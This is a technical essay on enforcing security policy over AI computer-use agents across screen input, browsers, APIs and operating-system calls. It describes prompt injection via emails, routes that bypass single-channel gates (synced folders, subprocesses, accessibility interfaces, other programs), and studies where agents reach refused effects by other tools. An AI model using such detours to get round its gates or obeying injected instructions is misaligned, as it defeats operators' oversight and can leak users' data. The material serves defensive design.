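# One enforcement point for computer-use agents across screen input, browsers, application APIs and operating-system calls

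## How a computer-use agent acts and what a reference monitor must do

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates a computer for a user. It reads the screen, clicks and types, controls a web browser, calls application APIs and runs commands. People use these agents to fill in forms, test software and do office tasks that involve several programs. The agent works with the user's accounts and files, so its errors have consequences outside the conversation. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a deleted file, a leaked secret and an unintended transfer.

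Whoever deploys an agent therefore wants rules about what it may do and a mechanism to enforce them. But an agent can often reach the same result in several ways. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to grant access to one particular code repository. The dialog box for granting access has a guard, but an equivalent command reaches the same storage through an unregistered handler, bypassing the guard.

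Computer-use agents lack a reference monitor, a check that every access must pass and that no program can alter. The term dates from 1972, and engineers devised the idea for mainframes that many users shared. To apply it to agents, we first need to understand how an agent acts.

### The agent loop

A model cannot press a key. It takes in text and images and produces text, and a second program, the harness, reads some of that text as requests for action. In its current developer guide, OpenAI describes the exchange roughly as follows:

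1. The harness sends the model the user's task and makes the computer tool available.
2. The model returns an ordered list of actions. In one example the list holds a left click at x = 405, y = 157, followed by the typing of the word "penguin". If the model has not yet seen the screen, the list may hold only a request for a screenshot.
3. The harness translates each permitted action into browser or operating-system input and carries it out, in order.
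4. The harness captures the new state of the screen and sends it back.
5. The model returns further actions, or stops requesting them and gives an answer.

The model can request nine kinds of action: click, double click, drag, move, scroll, key press, typing, wait and screenshot. The status "completed" on a request means only that the model has finished writing it. Nothing has happened on the machine yet, so ordinary code can still refuse the request. One of OpenAI's sample programs shows the model a fictional parcel-pickup page and refuses every action except screenshots and left clicks inside the rectangle of a single control. It measures the rectangle again just before clicking, because the page may have changed since the approval.

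One step of the loop can also include many actions. OpenAI recommends that its GPT-6 Astra model write a script, which the harness then runs in an isolated browser or desktop. The script can contain many clicks along with loops and conditions, so its actions may depend on what is on the screen when it runs. A harness that inspects only the script's text has to approve or refuse the whole script in advance. OpenAI therefore asks developers to apply their permission rules in the environment that executes the code.

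### The four channels

An agent acts through four kinds of interface, or channels, and a request looks different on each.

A request on the screen-input channel consists of coordinates and keystrokes. This channel is the most general, because it works on almost any program with a window, but its requests carry the least information about their effects. A left click at a given pair of coordinates may close a window or delete an account, depending on what the screen shows there. Chen and colleagues point out that a short delay between looking and clicking can be enough for the click to land on something else.

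Browser control acts on the elements of a web page. In OpenAI's browser toolset, the model receives the page's text and a list of elements with their roles and labels, such as a text box labelled "Name" and a button labelled "Create badge". It then outputs a request to type into the text box or click the button.

An application API accepts structured calls, each consisting of a named operation with named fields. Agents often call these operations through a tool server, a program that makes the operations available over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools.

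Operating-system calls are the requests a program makes to open a file, start another program or make a network connection. An agent that runs a shell command or script triggers these calls without going through an application window. The other channels also use them. For example, a mail program that reacts to a click must request a network connection from the operating system. But at this level the action appears as file and network operations, from which it may no longer be possible to identify the message being sent or its recipient.

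Shell commands and API calls combine many small steps into one. Chen and colleagues observe that this makes them easier to log and inspect but also makes each mistake more harmful, since a single call can have authority over many files or processes. A click can also do serious damage if it confirms a destructive operation.

### A customer list and four ways to send it

Suppose an agent works on an employee's computer in a sales office. It is allowed to read the customer list because the weekly report draws on it, and to send mail because answering customers is part of the job. The company's one rule is that the customer list must not reach an outside recipient. The agent could break this rule on any of the four channels.

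| Channel | How the list could leave | What the agent requests at the decisive step |
|---|---|---|
| Screen input | As an attachment in the desktop mail window | A left click at a pair of coordinates |
| Browser control | As an attachment in webmail | A click on the element labelled "Send" |
| Application API | Through the mail service's API | A send call with fields for recipient, text and attachment |
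| Operating-system call | By a command that passes the file to a mail or transfer program | The start of a process, which opens the file and a network connection |

The rule covers an effect, the disclosure of the list to an outsider, however the agent causes it. Each row of the table is a route, which is one concrete way of producing the effect, from the agent's request to the sink. The sink is the component where the effect takes hold and becomes lasting. All four routes may end at the company's mail server. A command that uploads the file to a stranger's web server has a different sink, which the company does not control. A gate is code on a route that can refuse an action before it takes effect. The rectangle check in OpenAI's parcel example is a gate on the screen-input channel, and it would not stop a command.

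An action can take effect before the agent clicks "Send". OpenAI counts typing sensitive information into a form as transmission, because a web page can pass on what a user types before anyone submits it. A gate that waits for the final click may therefore be too late to stop the information from leaving.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Suppose the agent is summarising email, and a message from a stranger asks it to forward the customer list to an outside address. This is prompt injection, in which content the agent reads contains instructions that it may follow as if they came from the user. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which fools people with plausible stories, more than crude orders to ignore previous instructions.

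David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* why prompt injection is hard to prevent. He compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent that attack with parameterised queries, which mark the user's input as data so that the database never interprets it as an instruction. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token from all the text before it, whether that text came from the user or a stranger. Developers can train it to give the user's text priority, but training doesn't guarantee that it always will.

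*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a related failure from long before language models. It tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write in a system directory because it kept a statistics file there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the company lost its billing information. Hardy attributes the failure to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user and the system, and no way to specify which to use for each file.

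The sales agent is in the compiler's position because it can read the customer list and send mail from the company's account, and the stranger cannot. *Kairos* (2026), a paper on controlling agents at the boundary of their environment, applies Hardy's term to an agent that follows injected instructions, since it serves the attacker while staying within the authority its sandbox grants. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes the attacker as the effective initiator of an action that uses the user's authority. An ordinary permission check allows the action because the account has permission to open the file and use the mail program.

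Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both names a file and authorises its use. With capabilities, the compiler would have written the debugging output using only the user's authority, and the write to the billing file would have failed. David C argues that no such remedy cures a language model, which he calls "inherently confusable", and that designers should instead limit the damage with deterministic safeguards outside the model. The two positions overlap, because narrow capabilities also limit what a confused agent can do, even if they leave it as confused as before.

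### Why the model cannot be its own gate

One could also train the model to recognise and refuse such instructions, which has worked quite well. The Decoder reports that no attacks succeeded across 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own tests of Claude Opus 5. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.0 percent of cases, down from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a failure rate of about 0.05 percent for attacks delivered directly in chat and 3.77 percent on average for instructions in content that agents process, which is the kind the sales agent faces.

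The rates also depend heavily on what the attacker wants. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) compared injections with a fixed goal to injections with a goal close to the user's actual task. On AgentDojo, a common test for agents that use tools, fixed-goal attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded within three attempts in 2.3 percent of cases. When the attacker wanted an incorrect result close to the task, the figure was 32.4 percent. For Claude Opus 5, it rose from 1.5 to 7.5 percent. When the nearby goal was harmful, attacks succeeded much less often, at 5.7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.8 percent for Claude Opus 5. If an agent's job includes mailing files to customers, an injection that tells it to mail one more file to another address has a goal close to the task.

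Newer models may well have lower failure rates. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol to jailbreaks, a related kind of attack in which someone persuades a model to ignore its safety training. But an attacker chooses the wording and can try again, and nobody can recall a leaked customer list. A gate is therefore still needed when the failure rate is low, even though it has to block fewer actions. OpenAI's guide tells developers to put controls in the application and the execution environment as well as in the model's instructions.

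### Three requirements and complete mediation

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) gave a good answer to the question of what such a gate must be like. The study was written for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson's panel assumed a malicious user who already had legitimate access and could run his own programs. That assumption fits an agent under a stranger's influence fairly well.

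The panel proposed a reference monitor, which validates every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of authorised types of reference. The hardware and software that implement it must meet three requirements:

- It must be tamper proof. If a program can alter the check, the check is worth nothing.
- It must always be invoked. If designers suspend it for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the other requirements themselves.
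- It must be small enough for analysis and tests "the completeness of which can be assured". Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in all cases.

Anderson used GCOS III, an operating system of the time, to show how the requirements interact. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but for input and output the program had to call the supervisor, most of which ran with that confinement switched off. The supervisor therefore counted as part of the mechanism, and together with its supporting software it contained 200,000–300,000 instructions, too many to analyse completely. The same reasoning applies to an agent's tools. If a mail program can act for the agent without passing a check, it belongs to the trusted computing base, the set of components that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold.

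The model itself does badly on all three requirements. A sentence in an email can change its behaviour, a script it has started may keep running without calling the model again, and nobody knows how to analyse a large neural network completely. Zhu and Wang therefore place the agent, its planner and the code it generates outside the trusted base.

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* turned Anderson's requirement that the check always run into a general design principle, complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They applied the principle to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. They also wrote that designers should distrust shortcuts that remember an earlier approval, because the authority may have changed since, and that the system needs a foolproof way to identify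 the source of every request. This last condition is hard to meet with agents, because a computer can establish that a request came from the agent's process but not whether the user's task or a stranger's email prompted it.

The classical scheme must also change so that the policy it enforces is about effects. Anderson's monitor looks up a user, an object and a type of access. In the sales office, the agent is allowed to read the list and to use the mail server, so each access passes on its own, even when the two together have a forbidden effect. Zhu and Wang describe this case, in which an authorised confidential read and an authorised external send, made through different interfaces, together disclose the data. Anderson's requirements for the mechanism still apply to agents.

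### Two meanings of "one enforcement point"

Saltzer and Schroeder pictured protection as an impenetrable wall around an object, with a guard at a door in the wall. Complete mediation requires a guard to check everyone who enters, but it does not specify the number of doors, so "one enforcement point" can mean two different things.

One enforcement point can mean a single physical gate. The operator puts the agent in an isolated environment with a monitor at its only exit. *Kairos* calls this confinement, meaning that nothing the agent does can take effect outside the environment until the monitor allows it. All four routes for the customer list then pass through the same monitor, as does any unforeseen route that has to cross the boundary. However, a monitor at the boundary may be able to inspect only network traffic, whereas one in the mail window could inspect the recipient and attachment.

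It can also mean several gates bound to one decision point, a service that returns allow, refuse or ask. In Zhu and Wang's design, each interface has an adapter that passes the agent's action to a normaliser, code that translates a click, a command or an API call into a common description of its effect. One broker then decides from that description, and a final check sits next to each sink. Sending the list therefore gets the same decision whether the agent uses webmail or a command. But the gates cover only the routes that somebody has found and registered, and Zhu and Wang say explicitly that their method does not discover omitted ones. Fail-safe defaults, another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, can reduce this risk. If the system permits only what it recognises, an overlooked route is more likely to end in a refusal that somebody notices.

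*Complete mediation* is thus an assumption that a deployment has to make true. *Stop Means Stop* (2026), which presents SoundGate, a monitor for agent frameworks, distinguishes two ways to do this. Developers can make every tool submit its effects to the gate before releasing them, which depends on their discipline. Or they can enforce it structurally, by intercepting calls in the operating system's kernel or by arranging the network so that tools can reach only the gate. The structural versions still miss effects that need no network connection from the tool itself, such as a write to a shared folder that another process acts on. If the sales agent saves the customer list in a folder that a separate program synchronises with an outside partner, the list leaves the company over that program's connection and bypasses any gate on the agent's own traffic.

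## What happens when one channel has no gate

The synchronised folder is one example of a general problem. A gate can correctly allow or block every request it receives and still fail to stop an effect, because the request that causes the effect never reaches the gate. If the sales office has a gate only on the mail service's API, the agent can still attach the customer list in the desktop mail window, and the same mail server will deliver it.

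A more accurate API gate still doesn't check what the agent does in the mail window. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Ring-0 by Default*, using Anderson's terms, that a check outside the model is non-bypassable only for the path it covers.

A gate on the API alone will still catch most of an agent's mistakes if they are occasional and innocent and most of them go through the API. But the operator can't count on the agent to prefer the gated channel. In *Hybrid Computer Use*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave several models the same choice of ways to operate a desktop, including the screen (screenshots, mouse and keyboard) and the accessibility interface. Programs provide this interface for screen readers, and an agent can use it to operate a button by name without moving the mouse. Of the calls that went to either, GPT-5.4 sent 80 percent to the accessibility interface, while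 Claude Opus 5.5 sent 94 percent to the screen. A gate on screen input alone would therefore receive nearly all of Claude's calls but only a fifth of GPT-5.4's, so a company that switched models could lose most of its coverage even if its rules stayed the same. These percentages exclude shell commands and scripts, which the models could also run.

The channel an agent uses also depends on what the user has installed. According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, the agent first looks for a connector, a ready-made link to a service such as Gmail. If there is none, it may use a browser, and after that the screen. Removing the mail connector would therefore move the same task to a channel with a different gate or no gate.

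### Four gates and four routes

The table below shows what each gate can do about the four routes for the customer list if it is the only gate. The entries apply if each gate sits where the agent's requests enter the channel and the operating-system gate covers every process on the computer. "Open" means the gate receives nothing from that route.

| Only gate | Desktop mail window | Webmail through browser control | Mail service's API | Command |
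|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen input | Receives the click and an image of the screen | Open | Open | Open |
| Browser control | Open | Receives the button's label and the page around it | Open | Open |
| Application API | Open | Open | Receives the recipient, text and attachment | Open |
| Operating-system calls | Partial: a mail program reads a file and contacts a server | Partial: a browser reads a file and contacts a server | Partial: a tool server contacts the mail service | Receives the new process, the file and the host it contacts |

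Nine of the sixteen cells are open. The bottom row looks much better, but file and network operations may not reveal the recipient. If mailing the list to a colleague looks the same as mailing it to a stranger, the gate has to refuse both or allow both. Anthropic says the sandbox for its coding agent, Claude Code, has this limit. Sandboxed commands reach the network through a proxy that checks each connection's hostname but by default does not inspect the encrypted content.

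The bottom row also holds only if the gate covers the whole machine. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start, but the agent's built-in file tools, tool servers and screen control run outside it. If this sandbox were the only gate, all three "Partial" cells would become "Open".

Operators can also close a channel instead of guarding it, and this may reduce performance less than expected. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 without the screen on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. It scored 66.1 percent, against 65.6 percent with the screen, but needed about 12 percent more steps. The difference in scores was within the variation between runs. Removing the accessibility interface instead lowered the score to 62.8 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 would probably lose more without the screen, since it does nearly all its desktop work there.

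### Three causes of an open route

An operator who has installed gates on all four channels may still have open routes. These routes have three common causes, which need different remedies.

The simplest reason a channel has no gate is that nobody listed it. The accessibility interface is easy to miss when an inventory starts from mouse, keyboard and browser. Takashita (2026), in *Reachability, Not Observation*, planted eight holes in a trading application and compared two ways to find them. A list of forbidden names found two. A check that traced which parts of the program could reach which others found all eight. Takashita also inventoried one coding agent's tools and found that removing every tool named for an effect left 5 of 10 classes of effect reachable. He measured only his own application and a single agent session, so the proportions may be quite different elsewhere. But a list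 of names can only contain what its author thought of, and only 30 percent of that agent's tools were visible when the session began. Refusing unrecognised requests by default helps, as does systematically testing route coverage.

In other cases the operator knows about the route, but the check covers a particular tool rather than the effect. In Claude Code, a rule against reading a file applies to the built-in file tools and to the file commands that the harness recognises. Anthropic states that it does not apply to an arbitrary subprocess, such as a script that opens the file itself. The sandbox has a separate setting for unreadable files, which applies to shell commands and their subprocesses but not to the built-in tool for reading files. To make the customer list unreadable on both routes, the operator needs a permission rule for the file tools and the sandbox for the processes. Lecture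 slides from UT Austin state that "tool-layer rules govern tool calls, not the processes they start". This gap is harder to notice than a missing gate, because an operator who tests the rule once with a built-in file tool gets a refusal and may conclude that the file is safe.

Another program may also carry out the act on the agent's behalf. Anthropic warns that clicking a link in a mail program may open the page in Chrome, even if the user never gave the agent access to Chrome. The harness can hide the Chrome window from the model, but it can't stop the link from opening. Operating-system gates have the same problem. On a Mac, users can allow sandboxed commands to connect to other services on the same machine, and a service that requires no authentication can then act for the command outside the sandbox. In both cases the restriction applies to the agent, while the other program uses its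 own authority, much as Hardy's compiler did.

Better rules on the agent's own tools won't close this last kind of gap. The operator can put a gate in the other program or at the sink, or can treat access to a program as access to everything that program can do. Claude Code partly takes this last approach. According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*, a user about to approve a terminal sees the warning "Equivalent to shell access". The agent may then click in the terminal but not type, and it may only view browsers.

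### How much protection agents have inside

Li and colleagues tried to find out how common such gaps are by treating agents as operating systems. Like an operating system, an agent manages files, starts processes and loads extensions. Their title refers to ring 0, the processor mode with full privileges, because an agent by default acts with all its user's authority. They took 116 mechanisms from standard operating-system textbooks and looked for a counterpart to each in agents' documentation and source code and in the research literature.

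Only 11 mechanisms had a counterpart that worked in essentially the same way, and 65 had none. Another 26 had a counterpart, but its protection depended on the model following instructions or on a check that another path bypasses. The remaining 14 worked so differently that the usual reasoning about operating systems no longer applies. Most of the missing mechanisms were protections, such as separate privilege levels, resource limits and logs that the agent cannot alter. In the three coding agents tested, access checks were in individual tools rather than in the process.

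The study excludes browser and computer-use agents, but a computer-use agent with a shell has the routes of a coding agent and several more, so there is little reason to expect it to do better. The counts are also somewhat uncertain. The researchers tested 25 of the 116 mechanisms, and 84 verdicts rest on their own analysis of documentation and design. The tests changed two verdicts, both from "missing" to "present but poorly protected". The researchers calculate that if those 84 verdicts were wrong equally often, at least half of the mechanisms would still be missing. The total also gives every mechanism the same weight, whether it is a privilege boundary or a debugger, so it is a better guide to where protections are absent than to how much risk that creates.

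### Refusing a call and refusing an effect

If checks on single tools leave gaps, a refusal should apply to the effect. A tool-level refusal stops only the calls that its rule names. *From Denial to Detour* (Lian, Tsai et al., 2026) defines effect-level denial in terms of *D*ₜ, the set of effects that the harness has refused up to step *t* of a session. It requires that no call executed after step *t* produces an effect in *D*ₜ by any route.

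The researchers used the OpenAI Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, and a real file server to compare two versions of a rule. The user asked the agent to put a file of invented customer records into a folder that an outside vendor collected every night, which the policy forbade. The policy treated the write itself as the disclosure, which is sensible when a second program will complete the transfer later. One version of the rule covered a single tool, and the other covered every tool that could write to the folder. Three models did ten runs in each condition.

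The tool-by-tool rule failed to keep the file out of the folder. With the wider rule, no file arrived in any of the 60 runs in which the policy forbade the transfer. In 30 of those runs, the agent made a call that the tool-by-tool rule would have allowed, so the agents' restraint does not explain the result.

A gate that refused everything would also have kept the file out, so it matters whether the agents could still do permitted work. In separate runs with no policy applied, the researchers allowed the transfer but simulated a storage fault, and the agents finished the task in 7 to 10 of every 10 runs. These runs show that the agents could recover from an ordinary fault, but they don't measure how often the wider rule would block legitimate work.

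With only ten runs per condition, a result of no failures is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about a quarter, at 95 percent confidence. More runs of the same test would add little for a rule in code, though, because the rule gives the same result for a given tool every time. The greater danger is that somebody leaves a tool off the list, since the rule would never block it. The file server offered a fixed set of tools, so the researchers could list those that write. On an ordinary desktop, any program with a save dialog might write to the folder, so a complete list is much harder to make.

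Lian and colleagues therefore also tested a memory of denied effects, in which the harness records the effect of each call it refuses and refuses every later call that would have the same effect. They ran it on four models in 43 scenarios, 24 of them high-risk, such as exporting all customer records. High-risk violations fell from 63 percent of runs to zero. Recovery from ordinary faults was 83 percent with no defence, 81 percent with the memory alone and 82 percent with a second measure in the harness. The memory blocked no calls in the 516 fault runs. When a second language model reviewed the calls instead, violations fell to 7 percent, but recovery fell to 9 percent because the reviewer also blocked most permitted calls.

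The zero follows from the design, because the researchers had given the harness a test for each scenario that identified whether a call would produce the forbidden effect. The experiment measures the overhead of remembering a refusal, which was low. A real deployment would also need a normaliser to recognise the same effect in a click, an API call and a command. *Metis* (2026), which describes a system for checking agents' tool calls, provides limited evidence that one gate can serve several routes. The system's permission gate decided correctly on one authorised and one unauthorised change for each of five routes, but the test never carried out the changes.

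The tools in the main study were also simulated. A call with the right arguments counted as producing the effect, and no second program could act on the result, so the study cannot show whether the memory would catch an effect that another program completes. The memory is also empty until a gate refuses something, so it doesn't help if the agent's first attempt goes through a channel with no gate.

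### The objection from better-behaved models

A gate on one channel may be enough for a well-behaved agent, which could learn from it that customer data must not go to the vendor and then stop on every channel. Lian and colleagues have some evidence for this view. Under the narrower rule, one of their models, gpt-6-luna, read a note in the folder about the vendor's nightly collection and declined the task in 10 of 20 runs before calling any tool that writes. Frontier models also resist most prompt injections in the tests described earlier.

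The same study gives reasons for doubt. In its main comparison, models went on to produce a refused effect at rates from 3 to 100 percent, and newer models were not reliably better. Moonshot's rate fell from 88 percent for kimi-k2.6 to 17 percent for kimi-k3, but OpenAI's rose from 46 percent for gpt-5.6-luna to 75 percent for the newer gpt-6-luna. The two models with the lowest rates also recovered from ordinary faults less often than the other seven. But all nine were low-cost models, and the researchers ran several with reasoning switched off. A frontier model may well avoid refused effects and still recover from ordinary faults, and these results can't settle whether it would.

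Even a perfectly obedient agent can break a rule that exists only as a check on one tool. If it happens to use another tool, it gets no refusal and may never find out about the rule. The operator could also write every rule into the model's instructions, but when Lian and colleagues added an instruction not to reach a denied result in another way, high-risk violations still occurred in 39 percent of runs. A stronger model would probably follow the instruction more often. But Anthropic, which trains its models to avoid certain risky actions, says these guardrails "aren't absolute" and tells users not to rely on them in place of blocking access to sensitive applications. The operator also can't tell from a model's better behaviour which routes are open.

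## Checking mouse and keyboard input

A gate on screen input receives only coordinates and keystrokes, which reveal little about what an action will do. Operators can't always turn off screen input, because some programs have no API or web version. The gate therefore has to determine what a click will do before passing it on, and how well it can do this depends on where it runs.

### The path of a click

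Apple's *CGEvent* documentation describes how a Mac normally handles a click. The mouse's driver puts an event in the queue of the window server, the program that manages windows and distributes input. The window server annotates the event and sends it to the target process, where the application's code handles it. An agent has no mouse, so the harness creates the event in software and posts it into the same stream. Code could block the click at five places.

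| Place | What a gate can inspect there | What it can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Model output | The kind of action, its coordinates or text, and often a stated reason | The request, before anything happens |
| Harness | The same, with the screenshot the model used and a fresh one | A click whose target is wrong or has changed |
| Input-injection interface | Coordinates or key codes, and the program that posts them | Input from a program, or one kind of input |
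| Window system | The event and the window that will receive it | Input to particular applications |
| Application handler | The operation, such as sending a message, with its recipient and attachment | The effect itself |

A gate in the mail program's handler has the most information and also catches messages the agent sends with a keyboard shortcut, but every program that can send needs its own gate. A gate in the harness covers all the applications the agent operates by screen, but it has to infer what each click means from a picture. It also misses input that bypasses the harness, such as events posted by a script that an agent with a shell may be able to run.

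A gate in the window system can catch mouse and keyboard events. Apple's *Quartz Event Services* describes event taps, filters that can observe and alter input before it reaches the foreground application. According to Apple's *post(tap:)*, a program's event passes through any taps at the location where the program posts it. Programs can also post an event into the stream of one particular application, so an operator should test that the tap receives those events too. An agent that presses a button by name through the accessibility interface may produce no mouse event for the tap to catch.

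Even at the injection interface, a gate can apply some crude but useful rules. Common Agent Runtime's *car-desktop 0.7.0*, an open-source component for operating a desktop, keeps clicks inside the target window's frame, restricts controls with destructive labels and limits the rate of input. The user can stop it by pressing Escape twice. Developers can't disable these rules in its configuration.

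### Permission to inject input

Operating systems already control injected input, but their controls apply to programs and devices, not to effects.

Macs have three separate privileges for this, which Quinn, an engineer in Apple's developer support, explains in *Clipboard manager rejected under Guideline 2.4.5 for using CGEvent.post*. PostEvent lets a program post input events, and ListenEvent lets it monitor input across the system. The Accessibility privilege is meant for assistive products and covers many things, including examining the interface of other applications. The system settings list both PostEvent and Accessibility under "Accessibility", so users can't easily tell which one a program is getting. Users grant access program by program, and Apple's *Allow accessibility apps to access your Mac* warns that doing so also exposes contacts, calendars and other information.

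Companies could previously grant the Accessibility privilege through management profiles, which configure employees' computers centrally. In *PPPC Accessibility Profile Not Applied on Golden Gate Beta*, an Apple engineer quotes documentation stating that macOS 27.0 removes this ability. Organisations can now set a default for each program, and Apple describes a consolidated prompt that asks the user for consent. A gate that itself needs the privilege, for example to read another program's interface, may therefore need the employee's consent. An administrator replying to dmccluskey (2026), in *New popups to manage, macos 27 beta 5*, suspects that the setting is now called "Device Control and Data Access".

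Windows gives every process an integrity level, which ranks how far the system trusts it. Microsoft's *SendInput function (winuser.h)* states that a program may inject input only into applications at an equal or lower level. This stops an ordinary agent from clicking in a program that runs with administrator rights, but not in the mail program, which normally runs at the same level as the agent. Microsoft's *User Account Control* guidance confirms that this restriction doesn't affect interaction between applications at the same level. It also describes an exception for programs with UIAccess rights, which exist for accessibility software and let a program operate any application's window.

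When the Windows isolation blocks an input call, neither the return value nor the error code identifies the isolation as the cause. The harness can't tell the block from an ordinary fault, so the agent may try again or switch to another channel.

Many Linux desktops use the Wayland display system. A program can request control of these desktops through a portal, which is a service between applications and the desktop. Flatpak's *Remote Desktop* explains that a dialog typically lets the user choose whether the program may imitate a keyboard, pointer or touchscreen. The permission can last for the session, for as long as the program runs or until the user revokes it. Once the user grants permission, the program's calls contain only positions, buttons and key codes. The program can also open a direct connection for input events. The portal's ordinary input calls then return errors, and a gate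 that watched only those calls would receive none of those events.

On all three systems, the sales agent needs permission to inject input before it can answer a customer through the mail window, and that permission also lets it click to send the customer list to a stranger.

### Working out what a click means

Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, tested agents on a checkout page with a "Place Order" button at x = 140, y = 247. A click at that point places the order only while that page is in that position on the screen. Models also differ in where they aim, as GPT-4o located the button about 50 pixels lower than Claude Opus 4.6 did. A rule written in coordinates could therefore hardly cover even this one button.

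A gate can recover some of the missing information from the accessibility tree, the structured description of a window that the accessibility interface provides. It looks up the element at the click's coordinates and finds, say, a button labelled "Send". If the mail program describes its window fully, the gate can also read the recipient field and the names of attachments. But the labels come from the application or web page and may be missing or false. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar check on web pages, comparing a model's reading of the screen with the page's underlying structure. The check caught misleading content in advertisements that the page marked as advertising, but failed for an advertising format without that mark.

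The window registry, the system's list of open windows, is simpler and less informative. It identifies the application that will receive the click, which is enough to enforce rules such as Anthropic's restriction on terminals, where an agent may click but not type. It doesn't distinguish a "Send" button from a "Close" button in the same window.

An image of the target can help identify what a click will do in any program that draws on the screen, but many buttons look alike. The most exact source of this information is the handler, the code that runs when someone presses the button, because it determines the operation. Using the handler requires analysing that code for each application, as the research system CSAgent does.

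Keystrokes need the same treatment, since their meaning depends on the window that receives them. Pressing Enter may start a new line in one program and send a message in another. A gate in the harness receives the whole text the agent wants to type, while a gate further along the path receives single keys and has to assemble them. Apple's documentation for event taps outlines an assistive program that collects keystrokes into words, reads each word back to the user and passes it on only if the user accepts it. A gate could likewise hold typed text outside the application until it has checked it, since typing alone can disclose the text.

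### The delay between looking and clicking

Even a correct reading of the screen can be out of date by the time a click lands. The model takes seconds to process a screenshot, and meanwhile a dialog may open or a page may finish loading. Security engineers call this delay a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. Xu measured a mean gap of 6.51 seconds (range 3.18 to 13.23) on ten OSWorld tasks with Claude Opus 4.6. A faster model would shorten the gap, but a script that performs several clicks without asking the model again may lengthen it for the later clicks.

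Freezing the whole system would close the gap, but it would also stop the programs that the agent is using. Xu's defence instead takes a fresh screenshot just before the click, compares it with the one the model used and cancels the click if any of three checks finds a change:

- The first check compares a square of 160 by 160 pixels around the target. It uses structural similarity, a measure that equals 1 for identical images, and cancels the click below 0.92. Ordinary screen activity left the value above 0.97.
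- The second check covers the rest of the screen. It counts the pixels whose brightness has changed by more than 20 on a scale of 255, and cancels the click if they make up more than 0.2 percent. On a screen of 1920 by 1080 pixels, that is an area of about 64 by 64 pixels.
- The third check looks for new entries in the window list whose titles contain words such as "security" or "warning".

Xu then tested several ways of changing the interface during the delay, with 45 trials of each. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.6. The misdirected clicks were counted in separate runs without the defence.

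| Change during the delay | Misdirected clicks without the defence | Clicks cancelled with the defence | Check that detected the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A banner appears in a corner | 0 of 45 | 45 of 45 | Whole screen |
| A dialog appears in the centre | 0 of 45 | 45 of 45 | Whole screen |
| A window covers the screen | 30 of 45 | 45 of 45 | Target in 30 trials, whole screen in 15 |
| A window appears over the button | 45 of 45 | 45 of 45 | Target |
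| A web page changes invisibly | 45 of 45 | 1 of 45 | Whole screen, by chance |

The defence intercepted all 180 visible changes and added less than 0.1 second per action. Without it, only 75 of the 180 corresponding clicks hit the wrong target, so many of the interceptions stopped harmless clicks. The window-list check caught nothing that the other two checks would have missed, partly because it does not count a window that was already open but hidden as new.

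Cancelling on any visible change could also cause false alarms. Xu saw none in 30 ordinary runs, but those runs were on a quiet test desktop, and the result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10 percent. On an employee's computer, a chat notification the size of Xu's banner would cancel the click. This is usually a minor problem because the agent can take another screenshot and try again, but a playing video might block the click for as long as the video runs.

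The last row of the table shows a more serious problem. The web page changed what a click on the button would do without changing any pixels, so comparing screenshots could not detect the change. The single cancellation was caused by unrelated movement in the browser. Xu proposes also checking the page's structure, which belongs with the other page-level checks in a browser.

The visible changes in Xu's trials came from a program already running in the user's session. In the sales office, such a program could probably read the customer list without the agent's help. The screenshot comparison therefore seems most useful against accidents, such as a dialog opening under the pointer. The screen can still change in the short time between the fresh screenshot and the click.

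### Checking the target and the stated reason

A model can also choose the wrong target on a screen that hasn't changed. *Visual Confused Deputy* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) extends Hardy's idea to an agent that authorises an action because it misperceives the screen. The model may misjudge the position of a button, someone may have altered the screenshot before the model received it, or the screen may have changed since the screenshot was taken. The paper's figures on how often agents click the wrong thing date from 2025 or earlier and are probably too high for current models.

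The gate runs outside the agent and makes two separate checks on every click. The first crops the screen image around the click point and compares it with reference images of permitted and restricted controls. The second compares the agent's stated reason for the click with permitted and restricted reference texts. A check passes only if the most similar reference is a permitted one, and the gate refuses the click if either check fails. Together the checks take about 14 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics processor.

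Liu and colleagues tested whether the gate detects wrong targets, using 260 screenshots from 26 professional applications, with one correct click and three simulated misses for each. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of misses caught with the share of refusals that were right; a perfect score is 1. The image check alone scored 0.889. Letting the text check add refusals raised the score to 0.915. At that setting, the gate let through 12.6 percent of the misses and refused 11.2 percent of the correct clicks. If errors were independent, a task of 20 correct clicks would have about a 90 percent chance of at least one false refusal.

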